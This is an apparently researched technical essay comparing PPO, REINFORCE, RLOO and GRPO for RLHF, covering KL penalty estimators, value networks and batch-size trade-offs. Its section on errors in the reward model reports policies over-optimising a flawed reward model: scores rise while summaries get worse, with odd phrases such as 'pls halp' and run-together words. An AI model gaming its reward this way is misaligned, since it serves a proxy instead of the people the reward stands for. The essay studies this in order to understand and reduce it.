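Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT with PPO in 2022. The largest policy had 175 billion parameters, while its value network and reward model had 6 billion each. The value network therefore added only about 3% to the number of trained parameters, and dropping it would have saved little memory. The researchers also mixed in gradients from pretraining text to limit the loss of ability on standard benchmarks. They reported no REINFORCE run, so InstructGPT's success is evidence that the whole procedure works, but not that PPO works better than REINFORCE.

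Lambert says it is "largely known" that ChatGPT's developers used a variant of PPO, and many early projects built on that. According to Ivison and colleagues, Meta trained Llama 2 Chat with supervised fine-tuning and PPO. The teams behind Baichuan 2 and InternLM2 also used PPO.

Google trained its first Gemma models, released in 2024, with a variant of REINFORCE and a KL penalty. GRPO spread through work on reasoning. DeepSeekMath was trained with it, as Brown and colleagues note, and the developers of Ring-1T used it in 2025 with their IcePop mask. These two models were built largely for mathematics and other reasoning tasks, so their use of GRPO is weak evidence about what works best with a reward model trained on human preferences.

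Software also influences these choices. Hugging Face's training library, TRL, still included an *RLOO Trainer* in July 2026, which makes RLOO easy to try but doesn't show who trains with it. Developers may also choose an algorithm for reasons unrelated to the quality of its responses. They may keep PPO because they already have a working program, or choose GRPO because a second large network won't fit in memory.

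## Errors in the reward model and the KL penalty

PPO and REINFORCE normally maximize the same objective, the reward model's score minus the KL penalty. Liu and colleagues describe this objective as the target of training and PPO as a practical way to reach it approximately. If the reward model's scores are wrong, the target is wrong too, and a better algorithm will only bring the policy closer to that wrong target.

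### One optimum for every algorithm

For each prompt, the objective has a single best policy, given earlier up to a constant:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why no other policy does better, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. Putting this into the penalised reward $r - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ cancels the reference model. Averaging over the policy's responses then leaves

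$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and negative for every other policy. Maximising the objective therefore means reducing the distance to $\pi^*$. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) uses this distance to measure how well different training rules work.

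In the earlier example, the reference policy gives response A (reward 3) a probability of 0.2 and response B (reward 1) a probability of 0.8. For the last column of the table, we assume that the reward model's score for A is wrong and that people would score A 0.

| | Probability of A | Expected score | KL from reference | Expected true score if A is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.20 | 1.40 | 0 | 0.80 |
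| Optimum at $\beta = 1$ | 0.65 | 2.30 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Optimum at $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.93 | 2.86 | 1.27 | 0.07 |

At $\beta = 1$, the objective is 1.40 for the reference policy and 1.82 for the optimal policy. A policy that always wrote A would get 1.39, slightly less than the reference policy.

A low $\beta$ also magnifies the reward model's errors. If the reward model overrates a response by $\epsilon$ points, the response's odds under the optimal policy are too high by a factor of $e^{\epsilon/\beta}$. With the $\beta$ of 0.05 that Stiennon and colleagues used, overrating a response by half a point multiplies its odds by about 22,000.

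Clipping, value networks and baselines do not appear in the formula for $\pi^*$, but the choice of algorithm can still matter. A real run usually stops before the policy reaches $\pi^*$, and the algorithm determines which policies the run produces along the way. An algorithm with a biased gradient may also move towards a different policy.

### Higher scores, worse summaries

Stiennon and colleagues tested how much they could optimise a policy against a reward model before its summaries got worse. They trained policies with PPO at different values of $\beta$ against an earlier version of their reward model, and labellers compared the resulting summaries with those written by the original posters. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, labellers eventually liked them less, even though the reward model predicted that they would like them more.

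The table gives each listed policy's KL divergence from the supervised model. The first, third and final reward models were trained on successively more labels.

| Reward model | Policy size | $\beta$ | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.3 billion | 0.35 | 1.8 |
| Third | 1.3 billion | 0.10 | 3.8 |
| Third | 1.3 billion | 0.07 | 9.4 |
| Third | 1.3 billion | 0.05 | 19.0 |
| Final | 1.3 billion | 0.05 | 18.0 |
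| Final | 6.7 billion | 0.05 | 14.0 |

The over-optimisation experiment used the third reward model. The most extreme policy with published summaries had a KL of 250. Spread over 48 tokens, this makes each token about 180 times as probable as under the supervised model. The policy's summaries of posts about gymnastics, a broken fridge and a roommate's rent all contain the phrase "negatively effecting" and end with "pls" or "pls halp", but they still give the rough gist of each post.

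Other tests in the study suggest where such patterns come from. The researchers added the irrelevant question "What should I do?" to summaries from a forum where people share embarrassing stories. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the version with the question higher 66% of the time. More than half of the training posts came from a forum about relationships, where people often ask for advice, so such a question may have been a sign of a good summary there. The 6.7-billion-parameter model made this mistake only about 26% of the time, but it scored a title repeated twice higher than the title alone in 42% of cases.

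The third reward model's training data also included little of the kind of text it had to score. Of its roughly 47,000 comparisons, about 2,600 included a summary from a PPO-trained policy, and that policy had a KL of only 1.8. For the final reward model, the team added about 12,000 comparisons that included summaries from the three policies trained against the third reward model.

With these additions, the final reward model held up reasonably well on summaries from the policy trained against it. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with labellers on 69.7% of pairs of summaries from the supervised model of the same size. On pairs from the PPO-trained policy, agreement fell to 62.3%. But agreement between labellers also fell, from 70.8% to about 60%, so these pairs were harder for people too. At a KL of 14, the reward model therefore showed no sign of having become worse relative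 to a human judge.

Over-optimisation can occur without a policy gradient. The researchers also used best-of-$N$ to maximise ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a human-written summary. Human preference also peaked and then declined, but the peak came sooner and was lower than with the learned reward models.

### Larger reward models

Repeating this experiment with people for every setting would be expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model. The gold model labelled the comparisons, a smaller proxy model learned from them, and the policy trained against the proxy. The researchers could then measure over-optimisation at any point by scoring the policy's responses with the gold model. They found that the gold score peaked higher when the proxy was larger.

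Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, see this set-up as a small-scale version of the real problem, in which a reward model imitates a far more complex human judge. But the gold and proxy models are both neural networks and may share weaknesses that people don't have.

Later results only partly support this. In Huang and colleagues' summarisation runs, only the 1-billion-parameter policies learned to exploit their reward model by running words together. But when Ivison and colleagues increased the reward model from 13 to 70 billion parameters, the average benchmark score after PPO rose by only 0.6 points. They measured this at the end of training, so a larger reward model might still have delayed over-optimisation in a longer run.

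### Comparing PPO and REINFORCE at the same KL

To test directly whether PPO and REINFORCE over-optimise differently, researchers would train models with each method against the same reward model at several values of $\beta$, then have people judge responses from models at matching distances from the reference model. Ahmadian and colleagues used only one $\beta$ per task for their main comparison and had no human judges. Brown and colleagues varied $\beta$, but they compared PPO with KLQ rather than REINFORCE and used a language model as the judge.

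Matching the KL would not be enough to compare methods fairly, because the same KL can mean different amounts of optimisation for different methods. In the comparison by Stiennon and colleagues, PPO needed a higher KL than best-of-$N$ to reach the same reward and similar quality. Best-of-512 has a KL of only 5.2. A comparison should therefore report the reward, the KL and human preference together.

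PPO and REINFORCE share the same optimum, which gives some reason to expect small differences between them, but runs that stop early could differ more. If one algorithm learns faster, it will also over-optimise in fewer steps. A developer who gives both the same number of steps could then mistake the slower one for the more robust one.

### Why β does not transfer

Ouyang and colleagues tested several values of $\beta$ for InstructGPT. Both 0 and 2 did poorly, and about 0.01 to 0.02 worked best. Setting $\beta$ to 0 removes the penalty for moving away from the reference model. At $\beta = 2$, a one-point advantage in score raises a response's odds by a factor of only 1.6 at the optimum, so the policy stays very close to the reference model.

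These values do not carry over to other reward models, because the optimum depends on the score divided by $\beta$. If the rewards in the two-response example were 6 and 2 instead of 3 and 1, the optimum at $\beta = 1$ would give A a probability of 0.93, the same as at $\beta = 0.5$ with the original rewards. So two reward models can rank every pair of responses identically and still need different values of $\beta$.

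Under the Bradley–Terry loss, a score difference of 1 should mean odds of $e$ to 1 that the higher-scoring response is preferred, but in practice the scale depends on the labels and the training. A reward model trained on labels with many disagreements learns small differences, and an overconfident one learns large ones. Some programs also rescale the rewards.

When the scores of the reference model's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the KL at the optimum has a simple form:

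$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta^2}$$

Under the formula, doubling the spread of the scores or halving $\beta$ quadruples the KL. In the runs of Stiennon and colleagues, halving $\beta$ from 0.10 to 0.05 increased the KL fivefold. This rough agreement doesn't show that the runs reached the optimum, because the formula assumes a normal distribution and only three policies shared that reward model.

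The KL penalty also depends on response length. If every token becomes 5% more probable, the log-ratio is 2.3 for a 48-token summary and 24 for a 500-token answer, so the same $\beta$ gives a penalty about ten times as large for the longer response. We therefore cannot tell which policy was more tightly controlled by comparing the $\beta$ of 0.05 used for short Reddit summaries with the 0.01 to 0.02 that suited InstructGPT.

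### In the reward or in the loss

PPO and RLOO normally subtract the KL penalty from the reward, while GRPO adds it to the loss. The two placements can produce different gradients.

The program estimates the penalty from sampled tokens. If $\ell = \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is a token's log-ratio, the three usual estimators are

$$k_1 = \ell, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\ell^2, \qquad k_3 = e^{-\ell} - 1 + \ell$$

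$k_1$ and $k_3$ equal the KL divergence on average, while $k_2$ only approximates it. Many developers choose $k_3$ because it is never negative and usually varies less than $k_1$.

An accurate estimate of the KL does not guarantee an accurate gradient. An update to the policy changes the KL in two ways: it changes the log-ratio of each response and also how often each response occurs. For an estimator $k$ with the right average, the full gradient is

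$$\nabla\, \mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla k\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[k\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta\big]$$

When the penalty is in the reward, the program treats $k$ as a fixed number and computes only the second term of the gradient. When the penalty is in the loss, the program computes only the first term, because automatic differentiation cannot pass through the sampling step. For $k_1$, the first term is $\mathbb{E}[\nabla \log \pi_\theta]$, which is zero, so $k_1$ gives the correct gradient in the reward but only noise in the loss.

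The table applies this to the two-response example, where the policy has raised the probability of A from the reference value of 0.2 to 0.4 or 0.95. A positive number means the penalty pushes the probability of A back down, as it should.

| Estimator and place | Gradient at 0.4 | Gradient at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| True gradient of the KL | 0.235 | 0.206 |
| $k_1$ in the reward | 0.235 | 0.206 |
| $k_1$ in the loss | 0 | 0 |
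| $k_2$ in the loss | 0.235 | 0.206 |
| $k_3$ in the loss | 0.200 | 0.750 |
| $k_3$ in the reward | 0.035 | −0.544 |

With $k_3$ in the reward, the penalty eventually pushes the policy away from the reference model. When the policy gives A a probability of 0.95, $k_3$ is 0.77 for A and 12.2 for B, so the penalty is larger for B, the response that the reference model favours.

With $k_3$ in the loss, the gradient belongs to a different penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, in which the two models have swapped places. Tang and Munos call the resulting regularisation "completely incidental", because it comes entirely from the extra term that $k_3$ includes to reduce noise. They also give the policy to which this penalty leads:

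$$\pi^*_{\text{swap}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{c - r(x,y)}$$

The constant $c$ makes the probabilities sum to one. In the two-response example at $\beta = 0.5$, this policy gives A a probability of 0.81 instead of 0.93, so the swapped penalty is stricter there.

Swapping the arguments of the KL penalty can make it far more lenient towards rare responses. Suppose the reference model gives a piece of nonsense a probability of one in a billion, and the reward model scores it 10 points above everything else. At $\beta = 1$, the optimum under the usual penalty gives the nonsense a probability of about 0.002%, while the optimum under the swapped penalty gives it 90%. The usual penalty penalizes the policy for writing what the reference model would hardly ever write, whereas the swapped one mainly penalizes it for no longer writing what the reference model would write,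 and that penalty is modest even if the policy keeps only a tenth of the original probability. This could allow much more exploitation of a flawed reward model, although the policy would have to find the nonsense first.

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested these choices on 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. They trained the models with RLOO on mathematics problems, using five responses per prompt and values of $\beta$ from 0.05 to 1. Putting $k_1$ in the loss made some runs unstable, probably because of the added noise. With $k_3$ in the reward, every run collapsed partly or completely. Training was stable with $k_1$ in the reward and with $k_3$ in the loss.

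Putting $k_1$ in the reward gave better final results than the other stable choice. At $\beta = 0.05$, the Qwen model's accuracy was 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19% higher on college science questions. For the Llama model, the gains were 16% on mathematics and 4% on science. However, the two placements impose different penalties at the same $\beta$, and accuracy fell as $\beta$ rose. Part of the difference may therefore come from the strength of the penalty rather than the bias of its gradient.

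The rewards in these experiments came from checking answers, so there was no reward model to exploit. This probably explains why a weaker penalty helped here but InstructGPT did poorly without a penalty. The experiments don't test whether the swapped penalty leads to more over-optimisation of a learned reward.

A KL penalty in the loss usually treats each token separately. Tang and Munos show that this ignores how an early token affects the KL of the text after it, so even $k_2$ in the loss gives only part of the gradient for a response with many tokens. If an opening word leads the policy into text that the reference model would rarely write, some of the later penalty should be assigned to that word. Putting $k_1$ in the reward and summing the penalties from each token onwards assigns the later penalties correctly.

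All four combinations that Shah and colleagues tested have biased gradients when an older policy generated the samples. The two stable ones still prevented the instability that occurred without a penalty in asynchronous training. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) finds that the gradient of $k_2$ also becomes biased on such samples, though generally less than those of $k_1$ and $k_3$. It describes an estimator with the value of $k_3$ and the gradient of $k_2$.

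PPO and REINFORCE can both put $k_1$ in the reward, so the placement of the penalty is not a reason to prefer one to the other. The placement is still worth checking in the code, because Tang and Munos found the faulty version in open-source projects, including Hugging Face's TRL, and in published descriptions of GRPO.

### Correcting the reward model as the policy moves

A correct KL gradient still leads to the wrong policy if the reward model is wrong. Ackermann and colleagues argue that part of the error arises because the reward model is trained on the supervised model's responses. A reward model of limited size cannot match human judgment everywhere, they say, so training finds the approximation that works best on those responses. As the policy changes, a different approximation would fit its responses better, and more comparisons from the supervised model would not fix this. The argument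 applies to both PPO and RLOO because both keep the reward model fixed.

Their remedy is to retrain the reward model on the old comparisons with new weights. The weight of a comparison between $y$ and $y'$ is

$$w = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{sup}}(y \mid x)\, \pi_{\text{sup}}(y' \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{sup}}$ is the supervised model. If the current policy is three times as likely to write one response and twice as likely to write the other, the comparison counts six times. This is the same reweighting that PPO's probability ratio performs, applied to the reward model's loss. In principle, the weights should change after every policy update. To keep the cost manageable, Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model only after a fixed number of updates. The method needs no new labels and no new responses for the reward model.

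They report better results than standard PPO and DPO on Reddit summaries and chatbot prompts. Their method also outperformed *Reward Learning on Policy*, a 2024 method that retrains the reward model on the current policy's responses without asking people to label them.

Reweighting can only use responses already in the data. At a KL of 3.8, a typical response from the policy is about 45 times as probable as it was under the supervised model, so a large set of comparisons should contain some like it. At a KL of 19, the factor is about 180 million, and tens of thousands of comparisons will probably contain no such response. A few comparisons would then carry almost all the weight. Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound that grows in proportion to the largest possible weight, so when that weight doubles, keeping the same bound takes about four times as many comparisons. They describe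 ways to limit the weights, such as raising each to a power below 1, but these bring back some of the bias.

Fresh human comparisons of the current policy's responses do not have this limit, but they take far more labour. Both OpenAI summarisation studies collected such comparisons.

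## When a value network pays for itself

Comparisons between PPO and methods without a value network usually use one batch size and one kind of task. Wei and colleagues varied both, and argue that which approach is better depends on how many responses go into each update, how long the responses are, and how heavily the advantages rely on the value network's predictions.

Nearly all the evidence for this position comes from mathematics, programming and similar tasks in which a program checks the result. These experiments do not test whether the position also holds for rewards learned from human preferences.

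### Larger batches remove noise but not bias

In the earlier two-response example, a biased estimate had the lower error with fewer than eight samples and the higher error with more. Wei and colleagues make a similar calculation for the gradient's direction instead of its squared error. Optimisers such as AdamW rescale each update, so the gradient's length hardly matters, and bias does harm only when it changes the gradient's direction. In the two-response example, the network's error halved the average gradient but didn't change its sign, so it would have done no harm with such an optimiser.

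Two numbers describe each method. The alignment $c$ is the cosine of the angle between the method's average gradient and the true gradient. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The noise scale $\nu$ is the variance of the gradient from one response, divided by the squared length of the average gradient. With $B$ responses in the batch, the expected cosine between the batch's gradient and the true one is approximately

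$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

To see why, let $\mu$ be the method's average gradient. A batch's gradient is $\mu$ plus noise whose squared length averages $\|\mu\|^2\nu/B$. The total squared length is therefore about $\|\mu\|^2(1+\nu/B)$, and the component along the true gradient averages $c\|\mu\|$. Dividing this component by the total length gives the formula. As $B$ grows, the noise term vanishes and the cosine approaches $c$, which doesn't depend on the number of responses.

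As an invented example, suppose PPO has $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 280$, and GRPO has $c = 1$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$. Both numbers are lower for PPO because its value network reduces noise but adds some bias.

| Responses per update | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 10,000 | 0.79 | 0.95 |

The methods cross where the two expressions are equal. With $k = (c_{\text{GRPO}}/c_{\text{PPO}})^2$, which is 1.5625 here, that batch size is

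$$B^* = \frac{\nu_{\text{GRPO}} - k\,\nu_{\text{PPO}}}{k - 1} = \frac{1{,}000 - 437.5}{0.5625} = 1{,}000$$

If a harder task doubled both noise scales, the crossover would move to 2,000. If PPO relied less on its value network, so that $c$ rose to 0.95 and $\nu$ to 500, it would move to about 4,100. GRPO's advantage beyond that point would also be small, since the two ceilings would be only 0.05 apart.

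Response length matters because longer responses can increase the noise scale. The gradients of different tokens' log-probabilities are uncorrelated, so their average squared norms add up. When the final reward lies between 0 and 1, the variance of the gradient estimate can therefore grow at most in proportion to the number of tokens. Wei and colleagues measured an increase with length on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, where GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 for episodes of 5 actions to 4,032 for episodes of 200.

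They also checked the formula against measured gradients on HalfCheetah and on Pendulum, where the policy swings a pole upright. The median error in the cosine was 0.003 on HalfCheetah and 0.015 on Pendulum. On HalfCheetah, PPO's alignment was lower than GRPO's at every checkpoint after the start of training, and its noise scale was lower in 66 of 90 comparisons. So on this task the value network usually reduced noise while adding bias, but in about a quarter of the comparisons it added bias without reducing noise. They did not estimate $c$ and $\nu$ for PPO and GRPO on language models, so the account there rests on training results.

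### PPO against GRPO from 4 to 4,096 responses

Wei and colleagues carried out more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. In each setting, PPO and GRPO started from the same policy and maximised the same objective, with ratio masking in place of clipping, so they differed mainly in how they computed advantages. PPO used one response per prompt, and GRPO usually used 16.

They also varied how much PPO relied on its value network. For each version, the table shows the weight placed on the actual reward at the first token of a long response, with the rest placed on the value network's predictions. The mathematics runs trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on responses of up to 4,096 tokens. In the terminal runs, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model typed commands into a computer for up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens, and hidden tests scored the result. The figures are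 average test scores in per cent.

| Task | Responses per update | GRPO | PPO, weight 0.00005 | PPO, weight 0.14 | PPO, weight 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
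| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| | 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| | 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

In mathematics, the best version of PPO led by 2.7 points with 4 responses per update and by 1.9 points with 16. With 1,024 responses, GRPO matched the two PPO versions that gave substantial weight to the actual reward and scored 2 points higher than the one that relied almost entirely on predictions. In terminal tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with 128 and 512 responses, and all three methods were within 0.6 points of each other with 2,048.

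The robot tasks isolate the effect of length better, because only the number of actions changed. On Pendulum, GRPO overtook the version of PPO that relied most on the value network's predictions at 4 episodes per update when an episode had 5 actions, at 256 when it had 25, and at 65,536 when it had 200. On HalfCheetah with 200 actions, the two versions of PPO that relied less on those predictions were still ahead of GRPO at the largest batch tested.

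In the same robot tasks, PPO with $\lambda = 1$ scored within 0.004 of PPO with $\lambda = 0.51$, on a scale from 0 to 1. At $\lambda = 1$ the value network is only a baseline, so most of its benefit in these tasks came without bootstrapping. GRPO in these comparisons did not divide by the standard deviation and took one fixed-length step per batch, which makes it the same algorithm as RLOO. The language-model runs did divide by the standard deviation, so they are slightly less direct evidence about REINFORCE.

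The terminal results are the most relevant to long tasks but also the least certain. Each comes from a single training run, so the error bars show variation between repeated evaluations but not between training runs. GRPO also sampled 16 responses per task, so an update on 128 responses covered only 8 tasks, while PPO's covered 128. A baseline averaged over the whole batch would also let each update cover 128 tasks without a value network, but none of the language-model runs used such a baseline.

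### When the extra computation is worth it

On terminal tasks, PPO with 128 responses per update scored 33.8% and took 91 GPU-hours, while GRPO with 512 responses scored 32.9% and took 342. PPO's total excludes the value network's earlier training, which took about 50 GPU-hours for all the PPO runs together. Adding all of that to this one run would bring PPO's total to about 141 GPU-hours, still less than half of GRPO's.

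With batches of 2,048 responses, the comparison reversed, and GRPO reached the same score with 18–29% less computation. In mathematics, GRPO with batches of 1,024 had the highest average score of any run and used less computation than every run with a larger batch.

Each terminal run made 200 updates, regardless of batch size. GRPO could have made about 800 updates of 128 responses with the compute used for a 512-response run. Wei and colleagues did not test whether that would have closed the gap. They also used the same policy learning rate at every batch size.

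The saving at small batches depends on generation using a large share of the compute. In the terminal runs, generation accounted for about 80% of GRPO's GPU-hours. *PEARL* (2026), a paper on training systems for such tasks, reports that generation took 81.8% of the running time in a programming experiment, even with four times as many processors generating as training.

### Setting λ by response length

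Wei and colleagues controlled PPO's reliance on predictions with a rule from Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*. For a response of $l$ tokens, the policy's $\lambda$ is

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}$$

GAE weights the one-step error $k$ tokens ahead by $\lambda^k$, and over a long response these weights add up to about $1/(1-\lambda) = \alpha l$. GAE's effective horizon is therefore a fixed share of the response length, whereas with a constant $\lambda = 0.95$ it is always about 20 tokens. With VAPO's $\alpha$ of 0.05, $\lambda$ is 0.8 for a 100-token response, 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000.

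The rule also fixes the weight of the actual reward for the first token of a long response at about $e^{-1/\alpha}$, which is about two in a billion at $\alpha = 0.05$. VAPO therefore relies on its value network even more than the version of PPO that GRPO overtook in Wei and colleagues' mathematics runs. *VAPO* does not derive a best $\alpha$, and *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO* (2025) leaves a theoretically optimal rule to future research.

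Yue and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and removed the parts of their method one at a time. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2024 for the changes that relate to the value network.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 60% |
| One response per prompt instead of 16 | 55% |
| Without the length rule | 45% |
| Without separate $\lambda$ for policy and value network | 33% |
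| Without value pretraining | 11% |
| PPO without any of the changes | 5% |

The 33% result provides a comparison missing from the experiments by Yuan and colleagues, which did not clearly separate the effect of the policy's $\lambda$ from that of the value network's. Yue and colleagues attribute the 27-point loss to the final reward fading before it reaches the early tokens.

VAPO scored 10 points higher than the published result of DAPO, which has no value network. The value network can't account for the whole lead, because VAPO also adds a term that directly raises the probability of correct responses, and removing that term lowered the score by 6 points.

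### One response per prompt

A value network also removes the need to generate responses in groups. In asynchronous training, GRPO has to wait for the slowest response in a group, and the finished ones grow stale in the meantime. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces SAO, which generates one response per prompt and uses it as soon as it is complete. SAO was part of the training of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

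Hou and colleagues take the baseline from a value network, which they update twice for every policy update so it keeps up with the policy. They also freeze its attention layers, the parts that combine information from different tokens, because these were the main source of very large gradients. The table gives accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks for a 30-billion-parameter model that could run Python code. Each update used 128 responses.

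| Method | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 80.4% | 53.3% |
| SAO | 97.3% | 74.8% |
| SAO, one value update per policy update | 95.0% | 69.8% |
| SAO, attention layers not frozen | 90.6% | 74.5% |
| GRPO with the same masking | 93.5% | 70.8% |
| Average of each prompt's last eight rewards as baseline | 79.8% | 55.3% |

SAO also beat GRPO on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, by 29.8% to 27.0%. But its advantage depends on training the value network carefully. When the value network's attention layers weren't frozen, SAO did worse than GRPO on AIME 2025.

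The policy trained with the running average in the last row learned almost nothing. With one response per prompt, a prompt's last eight rewards come from earlier passes through the data, so they probably reflected an older, weaker policy. This result is not evidence against RLOO, because its baseline uses responses from the current policy.

A batch of 128 is in the range where Wei and colleagues found PPO ahead, so the two sets of results agree. Hou and colleagues did not test whether SAO keeps its lead with larger batches. The effect of using one response per prompt is also unclear, since VAPO did better with 16. SAO's gain may come partly from fresher samples, which matter less when generation and training take turns.

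### Showing the value network the answer

Developers discard the value network after training, so they can give it information that the policy will never have, such as the solution to a problem. Wei and colleagues gave their value network for mathematics the reference answer and a worked solution, and gave the one for terminal tasks the grading tests and the target state of the computer. They cite earlier methods that use such privileged inputs, including *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) and *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026). They also cite *Best Practice Critic Optimization* for training the value network with $\lambda = 1$.

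A baseline that uses extra information adds no bias as long as the information is independent of the policy's next token, given the text so far. A hidden solution meets this condition because the policy doesn't receive it as input.

In mathematics, the extra information greatly improved predictions late in the response but made almost no difference near the start. At the last token, the network with access to the answer explained 97% of the variance in rewards, compared with 53% for a network without it. The better predictions barely helped the policy, whose average test accuracy changed by at most 0.3 points, so access to answers does not explain PPO's results in mathematics. Wei and colleagues made no such comparison for terminal tasks, where access to the grading tests could have mattered more.

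### Whether the value network causes instability

Yuan and colleagues traced PPO's collapse on long responses to a badly initialised value network. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, blame the policy updates instead. They reviewed 74 of their own mathematics runs and counted a run as failed if the policy's entropy fell to about a third of its initial level or nearly doubled. Entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its next-token probabilities.

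When the program made several updates on each batch, 23 of 29 runs failed. With one update per batch, 8 of 45 failed, including none of the 25 that averaged the update across 1,024 responses. The runs also differed in their starting policy, reward and length limit, so this was not a controlled experiment.

Splitting a batch also leaves fewer responses in each update. Twelve of 15 runs failed when the program split 256 responses into eight updates of 32 responses each. VAPO makes 16 updates on each round of samples, but each update averages over 512 responses, and Yue and colleagues report no crashes. The noise in each update may therefore matter more than the number of updates.

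The stable recipe makes one update per batch and sets $\lambda = 1$. These settings remove most of what distinguishes PPO, leaving what Ahmadian and colleagues called the vanilla policy gradient.

Li and colleagues then froze the trained value network and used its prediction at the end of each response as the reward, in place of a program that checks answers. With the raw prediction as the reward, responses became 73% shorter within 100 steps, because the network gave longer responses lower values even when they were equally correct. Correcting for length and converting the prediction to pass or fail prevented this. The policy then scored 41.1% on average over four benchmarks, close to the 41.8% of PPO with checked answers. But the starting policy had already scored 40.0%, so even PPO with checked answers improved it by only 1.8 points.

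### Short responses with continuous scores

If the batch-size account also holds for human preferences, a value network should be least useful for tasks like Reddit summarisation. Responses there are about 50 tokens long, which should keep the noise scale low, and developers have trained on batches of 512. In mathematics, with responses of up to 4,096 tokens, GRPO caught up with the versions of PPO that rely less on value predictions at batches of 256 and 1,024 responses. On this reasoning, the 2024 summarisation runs probably used batches large enough that a value network no longer helped, which fits the finding that REINFORCE did as well with a moving-average baseline as with a learned one. The inference is loose because noise also depends on factors other than length. HalfCheetah's noise scale was 4 to 11 times Pendulum's at the same length.

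Continuous scores probably weaken the case for a value network further. With pass-or-fail rewards, GRPO gets no training signal from a group whose responses all receive the same reward. Continuous scores almost never tie, so RLOO avoids this waste, which matters most when a batch has few groups.

Token-level credit also helps less if the network cannot yet tell a good response from a bad one. Li and colleagues tested how well their value network ranked attempts at the same mathematics problem from the opening tokens alone, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.53 after 256 tokens, 0.60 after 1,024 and 0.84 after 4,096. After 256 tokens, differences between problems accounted for 99.6% of the variation in its predictions. Early in a response, the network was therefore estimating how hard the prompt was, which is roughly what a group average does. These token counts do not transfer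 directly to summarization, because a summary is much shorter than a long mathematical solution and its first sentence may already show how good it is.

The value network's share of computing time also depends on response length. Suppose generation takes 80 units of computing time, the policy update takes 20, and the value network adds another 20. PPO then has to reach the same quality with at least 17% fewer responses than REINFORCE to avoid taking longer. If responses are short, and generation takes only 30 units while the policy update and the value network take 70 each, PPO has to use at least 41% fewer. These proportions are invented, but short responses do increase the value network's share, because generation is slow mainly when a model has to write many tokens one after another.

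### Long conversations judged once

A long conversation that receives one score at the end is more like the terminal tasks. It involves many decisions and takes a lot of compute to produce, so batches are likely to be small. The user's replies also add randomness, and a value network that takes them as input can separate the policy's mistakes from bad luck. These are reasons to expect a value network to help, but Wei and colleagues did not test conversations or learned rewards.

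Group methods are also impractical here because nobody can ask a real user to have the same conversation 16 times. A value network provides a baseline for a single conversation. Hou and colleagues simulated this situation with a writing task. A language model gave each text a reward of 1 if it was good and in the currently preferred style, and 0 otherwise, and the preferred style changed twice during training. SAO adapted faster and reached higher rewards than a method that used the average of the last 128 rewards as its baseline. This is the closest of these experiments to preference training, though the judge was a model, the reward was still pass or fail, and the averaged baseline lags by design. Hou and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not transfer to ordinary RLHF or to shorter responses.

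Ordinary GAE would compute an advantage at every token, including those the policy did not write, such as a program's output. SAO skips that output and compares the value network's prediction at the end of one of the policy's turns with its prediction at the start of the next. The same rule could skip a user's messages.

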